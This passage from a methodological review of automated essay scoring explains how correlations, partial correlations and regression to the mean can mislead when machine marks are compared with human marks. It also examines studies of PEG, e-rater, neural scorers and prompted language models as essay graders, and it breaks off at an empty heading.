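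Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven datasets, most of them dialogues and answers to questions. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. To allow for a common offset, they calculated how often each model gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same human label, and got an expected rate of 50%. This comparison does not account for noise in the labels, however. In the datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the raters, where the label itself may have been wrong. The items with unanimous raters are better evidence of shared error, but there were only ten.

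Another check is to add noise to the reference labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language-model judges choose the better of two responses, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. Randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels raised it only to 0.23. This small increase is reassuring if the labels were accurate to begin with, but essay marks usually aren't. In the example of the two machines, all of the partial correlation is spurious, yet lowering the human reliability from 0.60 to 0.50 raises it only from 0.78 to 0.82.

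A better remedy is to have a second person independently mark at least a sample of the essays, because the researcher can then estimate the reliability of the human marks. In the example, dividing 0.54 by the reliability of 0.60 gives 0.90, and the partial correlation falls to zero. Another language model is a poor substitute for the second rater. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This inflated the apparent accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same provider.

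### Overlapping features and suppression

When features are correlated, a feature's regression weight can have the opposite sign from its plain correlation with the marks. Suppose machine marks correlate at 0.60 with essay length and at 0.10 with the raw number of errors, and length and errors correlate at 0.60 with each other. In a regression on both features, the standardized weight for errors is −0.41, and the weight for length rises to 0.84. Statisticians call it suppression when including one feature strengthens the apparent contribution of another.

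Essays with more errors get slightly higher marks overall because they tend to be longer, but among essays of the same length, those with more errors get lower marks. A study that reports only one of these results will mislead its readers. Counting errors per hundred words removes much of the problem, and printing the plain correlations beside the weights lets readers see what remains.

Partial correlations can reverse in the same way. Suppose vocabulary variety correlates at 0.50 with human marks and 0.30 with machine marks, and the two sets of marks correlate at 0.70. The partial correlation between vocabulary variety and machine marks, controlling for human marks, is then −0.08. Machine marks still rise with vocabulary variety, but slightly less than their correlation with human marks would predict, so it would be wrong to conclude that the machine penalizes a varied vocabulary.

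Overlap can also make one quality look like two. If two features are both imperfect measures of vocabulary, each may have a significant weight in a regression that includes the other, because each contains some information about vocabulary that the other lacks. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.80, where the quality itself correlates with the outcome at 0.50. In samples of 300, both measures would appear to make a separate contribution more than 65% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by combining features that measure the same thing before they look at the marks.

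### Confounding by ability and language background

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Ability, for example, can lead students both to write more and to argue better. If ability correlates at 0.70 with length and 0.80 with marks, and nothing else connects length and marks, they will correlate at 0.56.

Language background and economic disadvantage can have the same effect. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) studied PERSUADE, a collection of about 25,000 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. English learners averaged 374 words and a human mark of 2.69, while other students averaged 421 words and 3.35. Economically disadvantaged students also wrote less and got lower marks than their peers.

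Kwako and Ormerod trained the language model XLNet to predict the human marks, then tested it on 10,356 other essays. To compare groups, they weighted the essays so that each group had the same distribution of human marks. XLNet still gave female students marks 0.06 standard deviations higher than male students, and Black students marks 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students. Kwako and Ormerod conclude that the model slightly magnified differences already present in the human marks.

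Matching on a noisy mark has the same weakness as holding it constant. Female students' marks averaged 0.23 points higher than male students'. If a quarter of the variance in marks is error, a female and a male student with the same mark will differ in their expected true scores by a quarter of that gap, or 0.06 points. For White and Black students, whose average marks differed by 0.30 points, the difference would be 0.08. A quarter is plausible for one rater, since the two raters' QWK in this collection was 0.745. The final marks draw on both raters, which would nearly halve these differences. An accurate, unbiased scorer could therefore have produced a good part of what Kwako and Ormerod found.

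Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether the scorer's internal representation of an essay contained information about its writer. They froze the trained model and fitted simple classifiers to predict students' groups from that representation. On nearly every prompt, the predictions agreed only weakly with students' actual groups, with a kappa below 0.4. The exception was English-learner status on a prompt about distance learning, where kappa reached 0.75. They did not control for the essays' marks or length, and they say they cannot tell whether the model uses this information in scoring.

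*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) asked GPT-4o to identify students' first-language background. When the model did not answer "uncertain", it was correct 75% to 87% of the time. Its scoring bias was larger for the essays it classified correctly. This could mean that recognizing a non-native writer lowers the mark, or that some essays contain more of the wording and errors typical of second-language writing, which would make the writer easier to recognize and might lower the mark directly.

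Analyzing each group separately removes differences between groups, and a regression can adjust for background if the data include it. Neither method removes differences in ability within a group, so a researcher has to change the essays to do that.

### Holding constant something the feature affects

Adding control variables can create an association as well as remove one. Suppose a human scores nine essays by adding one to three points for length to one to three points for argument, and a machine gives only the argument points. Each essay has a different combination of the two, so the machine's marks have no correlation with the length points. But among essays with the same human score, those with more points for length have fewer for argument. Controlling for the human score therefore produces a partial correlation of −1 between the machine's marks and the length points, even though the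 machine ignores length.

The human rater gives three of these essays a total of 4. One is short with a strong argument, one is medium in both respects, and one is long with a weak argument. The machine gives them 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Among essays with the same human mark, the longer ones get lower machine marks, and the partial correlation between length and machine mark, controlling for human mark, is −1 over all nine essays. The machine therefore appears to penalize length, even though length has no effect on its marks.

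In this example, the human mark is a collider, meaning a variable influenced by two others, here length and quality of argument. Holding the mark constant creates an association between them, because a longer essay can get the same mark with a weaker argument. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* advises against controlling for colliders, or for mediators, which lie on the path from cause to effect. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* adds that a badly chosen control can leave an estimate more biased than no control.

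The number of different words is a mediator if longer essays get higher marks partly because they contain more different words. Holding that number constant gives the effect of lengthening an essay without using any new words. This may be useful for studying padding, but it is not the total effect of length. A single regression also can't give the total effect of every feature in it. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhea in Kenya, recommends separate regressions when one risk factor influences another, and the same advice would apply to length and vocabulary.

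The partial correlation between essay length and the machine's mark, controlling for the human mark, shows whether length helps to predict the machine's mark among essays that human raters marked the same. But interpreting it as an effect of length requires a causal assumption that the marks alone cannot justify.

### Limited range, curves and pooled prompts

Correlations also depend on which essays are in the sample. In the running example, essay lengths had a standard deviation of 100 words. If a word limit halved this and nothing else about the scoring changed, the correlation between machine marks and length would fall from 0.60 to 0.35, but an extra 100 words would still be associated with the same increase in marks. Slopes are therefore safer than correlations for comparing assignments with different word limits.

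Correlations can also mislead when the relationship between marks and length isn't a straight line. Suppose a scorer gives one point per hundred words up to 500 words and no more points beyond that. For essays of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, the correlation between marks and length is 1. For essays of 500 to 900 words, every mark is 5, so the correlation is undefined. For the whole range, in steps of 100 words, the correlation is 0.89. Plotting marks against length would show the scorer's rule.

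Pooling essays on different prompts can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one prompt. Suppose essays on one prompt average 300 words and a mark of 2.5, while essays on another average 500 words and a mark of 3.5. Within each prompt, length and marks are unrelated, with standard deviations of 100 words and one point. Pooling equal numbers of essays from each prompt gives a correlation of 0.32. Differences between prompts can also inflate agreement. In Kwako and Ormerod's data, XLNet's QWK for all the essays together was 0.864, higher than for 13 of the 15 individual prompts. Researchers can avoid both problems by calculating the statistics for each prompt and then averaging them, or by adding a term for each prompt to the regression.

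### Many tests and unequal significance

Testing 33 unrelated features at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 82% of the time if the tests were independent. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/33, or about 0.0015, and relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value in turn. Kwako and Ormerod used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After this correction, none of their group differences within a single prompt was significant.

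Another mistake is to conclude that the machine and the human differ because a feature is significant for the machine but not for the human. Suppose that in 100 essays a feature correlates at 0.22 with machine marks and 0.18 with human marks. Only the first correlation is significant (p = 0.03 against p = 0.07), but they differ by just 0.04. Westfall and Yarkoni studied the same reasoning applied to two predictors of one outcome, and found that its worst false positive rate is typically 50% to 65%. Comparing the number of significant features for each scorer has the same weakness. In the coursework study by Corsi and colleagues, those numbers were 20 for the machine ensemble and five for the human marks.

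The correct procedure is to test the difference itself. The two correlations come from the same essays, so the test has to allow for the correlation between the scorers. A standard choice is Williams's test:

$$t = (r_{ML}-r_{HL})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{MH})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D+\bar{r}^{\,2}\,(1-r_{MH})^3}}$$

$$D = 1-r_{ML}^2-r_{HL}^2-r_{MH}^2+2\,r_{ML}\,r_{HL}\,r_{MH}$$

Here n is the number of essays and r̄ is the average of the two correlations being compared. For the running example's correlations of 0.60 and 0.50, 100 essays give t = 1.60 (p = 0.11), and 200 essays give t = 2.27 (p = 0.02). A test that treats the correlations as coming from two separate sets of 100 essays would give p = 0.32, because it ignores that chance variation in the sample affects both in much the same way. For Spearman correlations, a researcher can instead repeatedly resample the essays with replacement and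 see how much the difference between the correlations varies.

Measurement error in human scores can produce a statistically significant difference between the human and machine correlations with essay length. With a human reliability of 0.70, both correlations are 0.60 after correction for measurement error, but in a large enough sample the difference between the uncorrected correlations would still be highly significant.

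### Features that stand in for an unmeasured quality

Essay length is easy to count, unlike the development of ideas, which takes space. Suppose development correlates with length at 0.80, and both scorers respond only to development. The machine's marks correlate with development at 0.90 and the human's at 0.75. The machine's marks would then correlate with length at 0.72, and still at 0.53 after holding the human's marks constant, even though neither scorer counts words.

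Researchers might not be able to tell from a machine's marks on ordinary essays whether it counts words, as with Raters A and B. They can collect human scores for how well each essay develops its ideas and hold those scores constant, but the scores also contain error, so some of the correlation between the machine's marks and essay length would remain.

Correlations can still reveal a validity problem even when they don't show what causes it. If a scorer's marks correlated with word count at 0.95, length would explain about 90% of their variance, and qualities that vary independently of length could explain only the remaining 10%. The scorer would be unsuitable for judging argument whether it counted words or responded to some other feature that longer essays tend to have.

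These correlations can also rule out some explanations, including random error. If two scorers respond to the same true quality and differ only in random error, that error shrinks all of a scorer's feature correlations by the same factor, so the ratio of the machine's correlation to the human's should be the same for every feature. In the running example, the ratio is 1.2 for length (0.60/0.50) and 0.25 for errors per hundred words (−0.10/−0.40). If the sample is large enough to estimate these ratios precisely, random error cannot account for both, so the scorers must be responding to different qualities or weighting them differently.

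## Scorers trained on human marks

The earliest scoring systems compute a mark as a weighted sum of features, so anyone who has the weights can work out how an essay got its mark. But the weights don't show which qualities of writing lead to a higher mark.

### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page began work on Project Essay Grade (PEG) after a 1964 meeting at Harvard about analyzing English by computer. Page's chapter *Project Essay Grade* (2003) describes the method. People mark a sample of essays, software measures features of the same essays, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the average human mark. The software then applies those weights to new essays. A typical PEG model has 30 to 40 features.

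Page used "trins" for the intrinsic qualities that a reader cares about, such as fluency and diction, and "proxes" for the measurable approximations that a computer uses instead. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, credit the terms to a 1995 article by Page and Petersen. Average word length, for example, might be a prox for diction. A regression gives weight to a prox if the prox helps predict the human marks, whatever the reason for the association.

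Page's early evidence was a 1966 table, headed "Which one is the computer?", that gave the correlations among the marks of four teachers and PEG. PEG's marks correlated with the teachers' at 0.48 to 0.53, and the teachers' marks correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.61. Page argued that PEG had met Alan Turing's criterion for artificial intelligence, since an observer could not pick out the computer. But PEG was hard to pick out partly because the teachers disagreed so much. Their marks correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average, so a perfect predictor of the true score would have correlated with each teacher's marks at about 0.74.

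A later version of PEG did better in a blind test run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization. PEG analyzed 1,014 essays from Praxis, a test for prospective teachers, then predicted the marks on another 300. Its predictions correlated with six judges' marks at 0.72 to 0.78, while the judges' marks correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.75. PEG's higher correlations could be due to its lower random error, whichever qualities its features stood for.

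### What e-rater's weights mean

ETS has used its own system, e-rater, since 1999. The version that Attali and Burstein describe has ten features.

| Feature | What the software measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Rate of errors or stylistic faults per word |
| Organization | How many of the parts of a standard five-paragraph essay the text contains |
| Development | Average length of those parts |
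| Vocabulary level | How common the words are |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Similarity of the wording to essays that human raters placed at each score level |

The program standardizes each feature, takes a weighted average and rescales the result to match the mean and spread of a human rater's marks. The weights can come from a regression on human marks or from experts' judgment. In the regressions, organization and development generally had the largest weights, and the two topic vocabulary features together accounted for 15% of the total weight on average.

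These percentages are shares of the weight, not of the variance in marks, which depends on the squares of the weights. If one feature has 50% of the weight, five others have 10% each, and none are correlated, the first accounts for 83% of the variance. Real features are correlated, so there is no unique way to divide the variance among them.

A weight also applies to the prox, not to the quality it stands for. An essay with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion can get full credit for organization even if its main points contradict each other. A large weight on the organization feature therefore doesn't mean marks depend heavily on how well the writer organized the argument.

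Very different weights can produce similar agreement with human raters. Attali and Burstein tested e-rater on more than 25,000 essays from school writing, the GMAT business-school test and the TOEFL test of English. Weights fitted to each prompt and a single fixed set for all the programs produced scores that agreed about equally well with a second human rater. A testing company can therefore choose weights that are easy to explain, but researchers can't infer from this agreement which weights the raters themselves apply.

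### The dispute over length

Early versions of e-rater deliberately left out direct measures of essay length, as Burstein and Chodorow explained in 1999. Length can still affect the marks through other features. For example, the 2006 version adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, to avoid rates of zero. An error-free essay therefore has an error rate of 0.01 if it is 100 words long and 0.0025 if it is 400 words long, so the longer essay is treated as more accurate.

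The features for organization and development involve length more directly. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) lists the features of a recent version of e-rater. Two of them are the logarithm of the number of discourse elements, such as main points and supporting ideas, and the logarithm of the average number of words per element. If every word belongs to an element, these two features add up to the logarithm of the word count. For example, an essay with eight elements averaging 50 words has 400 words, and log 8 + log 50 = log 400.

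A scorer's marks can correlate with length more strongly than any of its features do. If a scorer averages two uncorrelated features that each correlate with length at 0.60, its marks will correlate with length at 0.85.

*An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) reviews earlier estimates of the association between essay length and automated scores. Enright and Quinlan found in 2010 that length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.77. Jones reported in 2006 that length accounted for 85% of the variance in scores from IntelliMetric, a rival system. Les Perelman argued in 2012 that e-rater's measures of organization and development depend largely on length because they count the words in each discourse element.

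In *Beyond Essay Length*, ETS researchers Chodorow and Burstein (2004) had already examined how much of the variance in human marks on TOEFL essays e-rater explained beyond what length predicted. In the running example, length alone explains 25% of the variance in human marks, and adding the machine's marks raises this to 50%. If the machine's marks correlated at 0.95 with length and 0.50 with the human marks, adding them would raise it only to 26%. Chodorow and Burstein found that the 1999 version of e-rater added little beyond length. The 2001 version did significantly better, which they attribute to its greater use of topical content and varied vocabulary.

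The correlation with length also depends on how the features are weighted. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) found that weighting every feature equally lowered this correlation significantly, while the scores remained just as reliable. At least some of e-rater's association with length was therefore avoidable.

Attali and Burstein accept that a scorer that only counts words would not be valid, even though it can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. They argue for comparing scores on different essays by the same student instead. Among almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays, the correlation between scores on the two essays was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human raters. After allowing for random error, they estimated that e-rater and the human raters ranked students almost identically.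 This evidence doesn't settle the question of length, because a word counter might also do well on this test. Students who write a long essay on one topic probably write a long one on the next.

These studies examined versions of e-rater that are now about 20 years old. They show that its scores followed length closely, but that by 2001 the scores were also related to human marks in ways that length didn't explain. They don't show how much credit for length is too much, since human raters also give longer essays higher marks. Testing whether length itself raises a score requires experiments, including ones in which people write essays to fool e-rater.

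### Which qualities e-rater's scores follow

Barkaoui and Woodworth compared e-rater's overall scores with human ratings of separate qualities. The 192 essays came from 48 Chinese high-school students, who each did the same two TOEFL tasks before and after nine months of English classes. Students argued for an opinion in the independent task and summarized a lecture and a reading passage in the integrated task. Two raters judged each quality, and different qualities had different raters so that an impression of one would not affect the mark for another.

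E-rater's scores correlated with word count at 0.83 to 0.89 in the four sets of essays. The table shows their correlations with the human ratings before and after holding length constant, along with the average correlation between pairs of human raters.

| Quality | Two human raters | Two human raters, given length | e-rater with human ratings | e-rater with human ratings, given length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
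| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.45 |
| Cohesion | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Organization | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.72 | −0.23 to 0.26 |
| Formal register | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Voice | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.67 | −0.24 to 0.44 |
| Argument (independent task) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.14 and 0.24 |
| Use of sources (integrated task) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.57 and 0.85 | −0.10 and 0.54 |

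Human raters still agreed closely about the quality of argument after the researchers held length constant, so they were responding to something other than length. E-rater's scores correlated only weakly with the argument ratings after the same adjustment. With 48 essays in each set, the 95% confidence interval around the higher correlation, 0.24, runs from about −0.05 to 0.49, so even its upper end is far below 0.85. E-rater therefore seems to miss much of what people recognize as a good argument, even though its scores correlated with their ratings at more than 0.50 before the adjustment.

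The results for cohesion and coherence are less clear. With 48 essays, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant. None of the four figures for cohesion is significant, but they are similar enough to suggest a modest association. For coherence, which the table above omits, the published table and text disagree. The partial correlations fit the text better, so two values in the published table are probably swapped.

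Some associations also differed between tasks. In the second round of essays, e-rater's scores correlated with organization at 0.72 on the integrated task and 0.44 on the independent one. Their correlations with voice were 0.36 on the integrated task and 0.67 on the independent one. An e-rater score may therefore reflect different qualities in different tasks. But Barkaoui and Woodworth made many comparisons in a small sample without correcting for the number of tests, and some of the differences they report as significant are significant only in a one-sided test.

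### The French certification study

Newer trained scorers are neural networks, which learn their own representations of a text instead of relying on a short list of features. Their weights are available but too numerous to interpret directly, so researchers compare feature profiles. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, published in June 2026, does this with an unusually large set of 27,683 essays from the Test de connaissance du français, a French proficiency exam. The essays answer 852 prompts and come from candidates with 164 everyday languages. Two raters placed each essay on the European scale of language proficiency, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. Each essay's reference level combined the raters' judgments with the candidate's overall result.

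The researchers trained eight models, all based on CamemBERT, a neural network for French text. One received only the essay. Three combined the network's representation of the essay with 48 linguistic features, and two learned to predict the features as a side task. The last two passed the network's predictions and the features to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They trained each model ten times on different parts of the data and tested it on essays left out of its training.

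The 48 features include measures of vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and errors. The rate of errors had the strongest correlation with the reference levels, at −0.79, followed by overall grammatical errors at −0.73. Vocabulary variety correlated at 0.64, syllables per word at 0.60 and sentence length at 0.43. The features leave out word count, and the researchers chose them partly because they correlated with proficiency, so the profiles can't show whether people and models differ on length or on features that have little to do with the reference level.

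For each rater and model, the researchers subtracted the scores' correlation with each feature from the reference levels' correlation with that feature, then averaged the differences.

| Essays | Number | Human raters' correlations | Models' correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,683 | 0.01 lower than the reference | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| Raters chose the same level | 14,141 | Same as the reference | 0.01 to 0.02 higher |
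| Raters one level apart | 12,750 | 0.01 lower | 0.02 to 0.03 higher |
| Raters two levels apart | 791 | 0.06 lower | 0.05 to 0.06 higher |

The study's text puts the models' overall shift at about 0.01, but its table gives 0.02 for most of them. Either way, the average profiles are nearly identical. The researchers conclude that people and models apply the rubric similarly, except on the hardest essays, where human raters may use information that the features don't capture. Random error could also explain that exception. When two raters are two levels apart, at least one must differ from the reference level, which weakens that rater's correlations with every feature. On these essays, the raters' levels correlated with the reference at only 0.67, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the models.

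The averages may also hide larger differences, because positive and negative changes may have partly cancelled. The study doesn't mention taking absolute values, and 32 of the 48 features correlate positively with the reference levels while 16 correlate negatively. If a model's correlations were all 10% stronger than the reference's, the average absolute change would be 0.04, but the average with signs kept would be only 0.01. The study reports a standard deviation below 0.001 for the shifts but doesn't make clear whether this is variation across features or across training runs. Publishing each scorer's full profile would show whether changes cancelled.

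### Why training produces matching profiles

A close match is what one would expect from a scorer trained on human marks. Because the errors of a least-squares regression do not correlate with its features,

$$r_{\hat{H}x} = \frac{r_{Hx}}{R}$$

Here x is a feature, H is the human mark, Ĥ is the predicted mark, and R is the correlation between human and predicted marks. If a feature correlates with human marks at 0.60 and R is 0.90, the feature correlates with predicted marks at 0.67. For every feature, the correlation with predicted marks is larger than the correlation with human marks by the same factor, 1/R.

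The equation is exact only for linear regression on the essays used to fit it, but training also pushes a neural network towards satisfying it. If the network's errors still correlated with vocabulary variety, for example, further training could usually reduce them by adjusting the predictions for vocabulary. Much the same profile should then appear on new essays from the same exam. This would also explain why the French models' correlations were slightly higher than the reference's.

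High agreement between human and machine marks doesn't guarantee that a feature correlates equally with both. If the two sets of marks correlate at 0.90, and a feature correlates with the human marks at 0.60, its correlation with the machine marks could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Training the scorer on human marks makes a value near 0.60 much more likely. Chung and Baker warned in 2003 that such training may also reproduce the raters' biases.

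In the French study, one model worked only from the text, while others put explicit error counts through a random forest, yet their average shifts differed by no more than 0.02. Since such different methods produced nearly the same profile, a match with the human profile doesn't show that any of the models works like a human rater.

The model that agreed best with the reference levels, one of the two that used a random forest, provides more direct evidence of a difference. The researchers classified the errors in 308 essays by hand and compared the error rates with the model's mistakes. Among A1 and A2 essays, the model gave lower marks relative to the reference to those with more vocabulary and spelling errors, with correlations of −0.53 and −0.45. The researchers found no significant association from B1 to C1.

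One candidate wrote "mont sanc" for "mon sac" ("my bag") and made many similar mistakes. Human raters placed the essay at B1 because of its fluency and sentence structure, but the model placed it at A1. Another candidate wrote "è" almost everywhere that French has "e", possibly because of a keyboard problem. Human raters gave that essay B1 or B2, and the model again gave A1. In both cases the spelling seems to have affected the model's rating more than the human ratings. Two essays aren't enough to establish how common this is, and differences on a few unusual essays barely affect a correlation computed over 27,683 essays.

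### Attributing a mark to individual words

Researchers use token attribution to try to explain a neural scorer's mark on a particular essay. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark that the network processes as a unit. As the network processes an essay, it mixes information from different tokens. A method called DecompX tracks how much each original token contributes to the result at every layer.

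Zhang and colleagues applied DecompX to scorers based on a 12-layer version of the neural network DeBERTa. They trained a separate scorer for each of seven prompts from the PERSUADE collection. The scorers trained on all the available student essays reached a QWK of 0.77 to 0.89 on essays held back for testing.

One essay about driverless cars got a 1 from the human rater and a 3 from the scorer. Zhang and colleagues agreed with the human that the essay lacked a coherent argument. DecompX gave high importance to "driverless" and "car", which both appear in the prompt, so the scorer may have given the higher mark because the student repeated the prompt's words. This explanation for a single mark could not be found from a feature profile, because a profile averages over many essays.

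Zhang and colleagues also looked for words that might explain differences between groups. On the same prompt, the scorer's marks for Asian and Pacific Islander students were more than 0.2 standard deviations higher than the human marks. The important tokens in these students' essays included "driverless", "cause" and "so". After the researchers added essays generated by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1, and the groups' lists of important tokens became more similar. But the test sets contained only 15 to 43 essays by students in this group. Most of the tokens on the lists were also punctuation marks or common words such as "to" and "the", which are hard to connect with any quality of writing.

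Zhang and colleagues' measure of importance adds to the uncertainty. Their scorer computes a mark from a final list of 384 numbers, giving each its own learned weight, but their measure takes a plain average of a token's contributions to those numbers. If there were only two numbers, with weights of 1 and −1, and a token added 2 to both, its average contribution would be 2 but its effect on the mark would be zero. The measure also counts only what a token contributes at its own position in the text, although the network passes information between positions. A high value therefore shows that a token is prominent in the network's representation, but not that it raised the mark.

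Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show which replacement words would raise or lower a score, and that it gives weak results for long texts. It also works token by token, whereas the quality of an argument depends on how sentences relate. Attribution is more useful for suggesting what to test. For example, if the scorer rewards the prompt's vocabulary, replacing "driverless car" with "self-driving vehicle" throughout an essay should lower the essay's mark. Analyzing the network's activations could show whether it represents larger properties of the text, such as organization.

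## Prompted language models and human raters on school and learner essays

Fitting a trained scorer to human scores pushes its feature profile towards that of the human raters. A prompted scorer has no such step, so its profile can differ from the human one in any direction.

In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), an early comparison of prompted models with human raters, Anindita Kundu and Denilson Barbosa had ChatGPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama mark essays from two of the eight tasks in ASAP, the public collection of American school essays. Task 1 was a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and Task 7 was a story about patience. Both models generally gave lower marks than the human raters, and ChatGPT marked more harshly than Llama.

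Kundu and Barbosa also correlated the marks with features such as length, connectives, readability and mistakes. Human marks correlated strongly with length. The correlation with length was moderate in most cases for Llama's marks and almost absent for ChatGPT's. Kundu and Barbosa write in their abstract that none of the features generally correlates strongly with human or model marks, which may be fair for most features but not for length and human marks.

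ChatGPT's weak correlation with length doesn't prove that it ignored length. Marks correlate weakly with every feature if they contain a lot of random error or nearly all fall into one category. For example, if a scorer gave a 2 to the longest tenth of the essays and a 1 to the rest, length alone would decide the marks, but the correlation would be only 0.58 if lengths were normally distributed. Such bunching may have weakened GPT-3.5's correlation, since a later study of the same tasks found its marks on Task 7 bunched near the bottom of the scale.

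### Six models on 5,269 essays

In that later study, Mathew and colleagues, including Kundu and Barbosa, used both ASAP tasks again and added essays from DREsS, a collection written by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. Task 1 has 1,783 essays averaging 410 words, Task 7 has 1,569 averaging 192, and the DREsS set has 1,917 averaging 361, on 59 prompts. Each model received the essay prompt, the rubric, the range of marks and the essay, and had to return a mark with a short explanation.

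The table shows how closely each model's marks matched the human raters' marks. Each cell gives the correlation, followed by QWK. For the ASAP tasks, the model's marks are compared with those of the first of two human raters.

| Scorer | ASAP Task 1 | ASAP Task 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.72 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.12 |
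| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 / 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.39 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.19 |

On the ASAP tasks, every model agreed with the first rater much less closely than the second rater did. Random error in the human marks can't explain this, because a perfect predictor of the true score would still correlate with each rater at about 0.85.

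QWK is far below the correlation in most cells, so much of the disagreement is about severity or spread rather than which essays are better. On Task 1, Llama 3's marks differed from the first rater's by an average of 1.25 points on a scale from 1 to 6, while the two human raters differed by 0.35 points. If Llama 3's marks had the same spread as the human ones, a gap of 1.34 standard deviations between the two averages would lower QWK to 0.30 even with a correlation of 0.57. Adding a constant to every Llama 3 mark would close that gap without changing any correlation with a linguistic feature. A low QWK is therefore poor evidence that a model uses different features from human raters.

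Newer models did not consistently agree better with human raters. GPT-5 mini correlated less strongly with them than GPT-4.1 did on all three sets, and Llama 4 correlated less strongly than Llama 3 on both ASAP tasks but more strongly on DREsS. Models from the same family often correlated more closely with each other than with the human raters, which Mathew and colleagues take as a sign of shared grading strategies.

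### Sorting essays by the human mark

Mathew and colleagues conclude that models overrate short, underdeveloped essays and mark down well-developed ones for small errors. They subtracted the human mark from each model's mark and found that the difference was usually highest for the essays with the lowest human marks and fell steadily as the human mark rose. They then read essays with large differences. Those that people had marked low were readable but short, with little support for their claims and some language errors. Those that people had marked high were well developed but contained minor mistakes.

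Part of this pattern would appear with any two scorers whose marks correlate imperfectly. In the running example, the human and machine marks correlate at 0.70. Both average 3 and have a standard deviation of 1, so neither scorer uses a narrower range than the other. The table shows the same essays sorted first by one scorer's marks and then by the other's.

| Essays selected | Average human mark | Average machine mark | Machine minus human |
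|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark of 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Human mark of 5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| Machine mark of 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Machine mark of 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | +0.6 |

When essays are sorted by human mark, the machine's marks look too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones. The pattern reverses when the essays are sorted by machine mark. This is regression to the mean. An extreme mark from one scorer is often due partly to that scorer's random error or particular biases, which the other scorer doesn't share.

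If the relationship is linear, the average difference for essays with human mark h is

$$(\bar{M}-\bar{H}) - \left(1 - r\,\frac{s_M}{s_H}\right)(h-\bar{H})$$

where the bars denote averages, s denotes a standard deviation, and r is the correlation between the two scorers. The second term makes the difference fall as h rises unless the machine's marks are spread much more widely than the human's. With a correlation of 0.70, they would need 1.43 times the spread. A program that drew marks at random from the human distribution would use the whole scale, but its difference from the human mark would fall by a full point for each extra human point. On this kind of plot, it would look like the most compressed scorer possible.

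On Task 1, the two human raters' QWK and correlation are both 0.72, so their averages and spreads must be nearly equal. If a researcher sorted the essays by the first rater's mark, the second rater's marks would also seem compressed. By the formula, the second rater's mark minus the first's would fall by 0.28 points for each extra point the first rater gave. Llama 3's correlation is 0.57, so the fall would be 0.43 points if its marks had the same spread as the human ones. In that case, about two-thirds of Llama 3's slope would also appear with a second human rater.

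Mathew and colleagues report similar results when they use the second rater's marks instead of the first's. The problem remains, because they still sort the essays by the same mark they subtract. Sorting by one rater's mark and subtracting the other's would help. The slope for Llama 3 would then be 0.57 − 0.72, or −0.15, under the same assumption, and the slope for a machine that matched the true scores exactly would be zero.

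Some of the compression is probably real, because most of the models' marks on Task 7 were concentrated around the middle of the scale, a pattern that is visible without reference to human marks. But not every model overrated weak essays on every task. On Task 1, only Llama 2 and GPT-5 mini clearly gave the lowest-marked essays higher marks than people did. On Task 7, the models gave lower marks than people at most levels. On DREsS, Llama 2 gave higher marks than people at most levels, while the other models showed the expected pattern of higher marks for weak essays and lower marks for strong ones.

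### Do the models overrate short essays?

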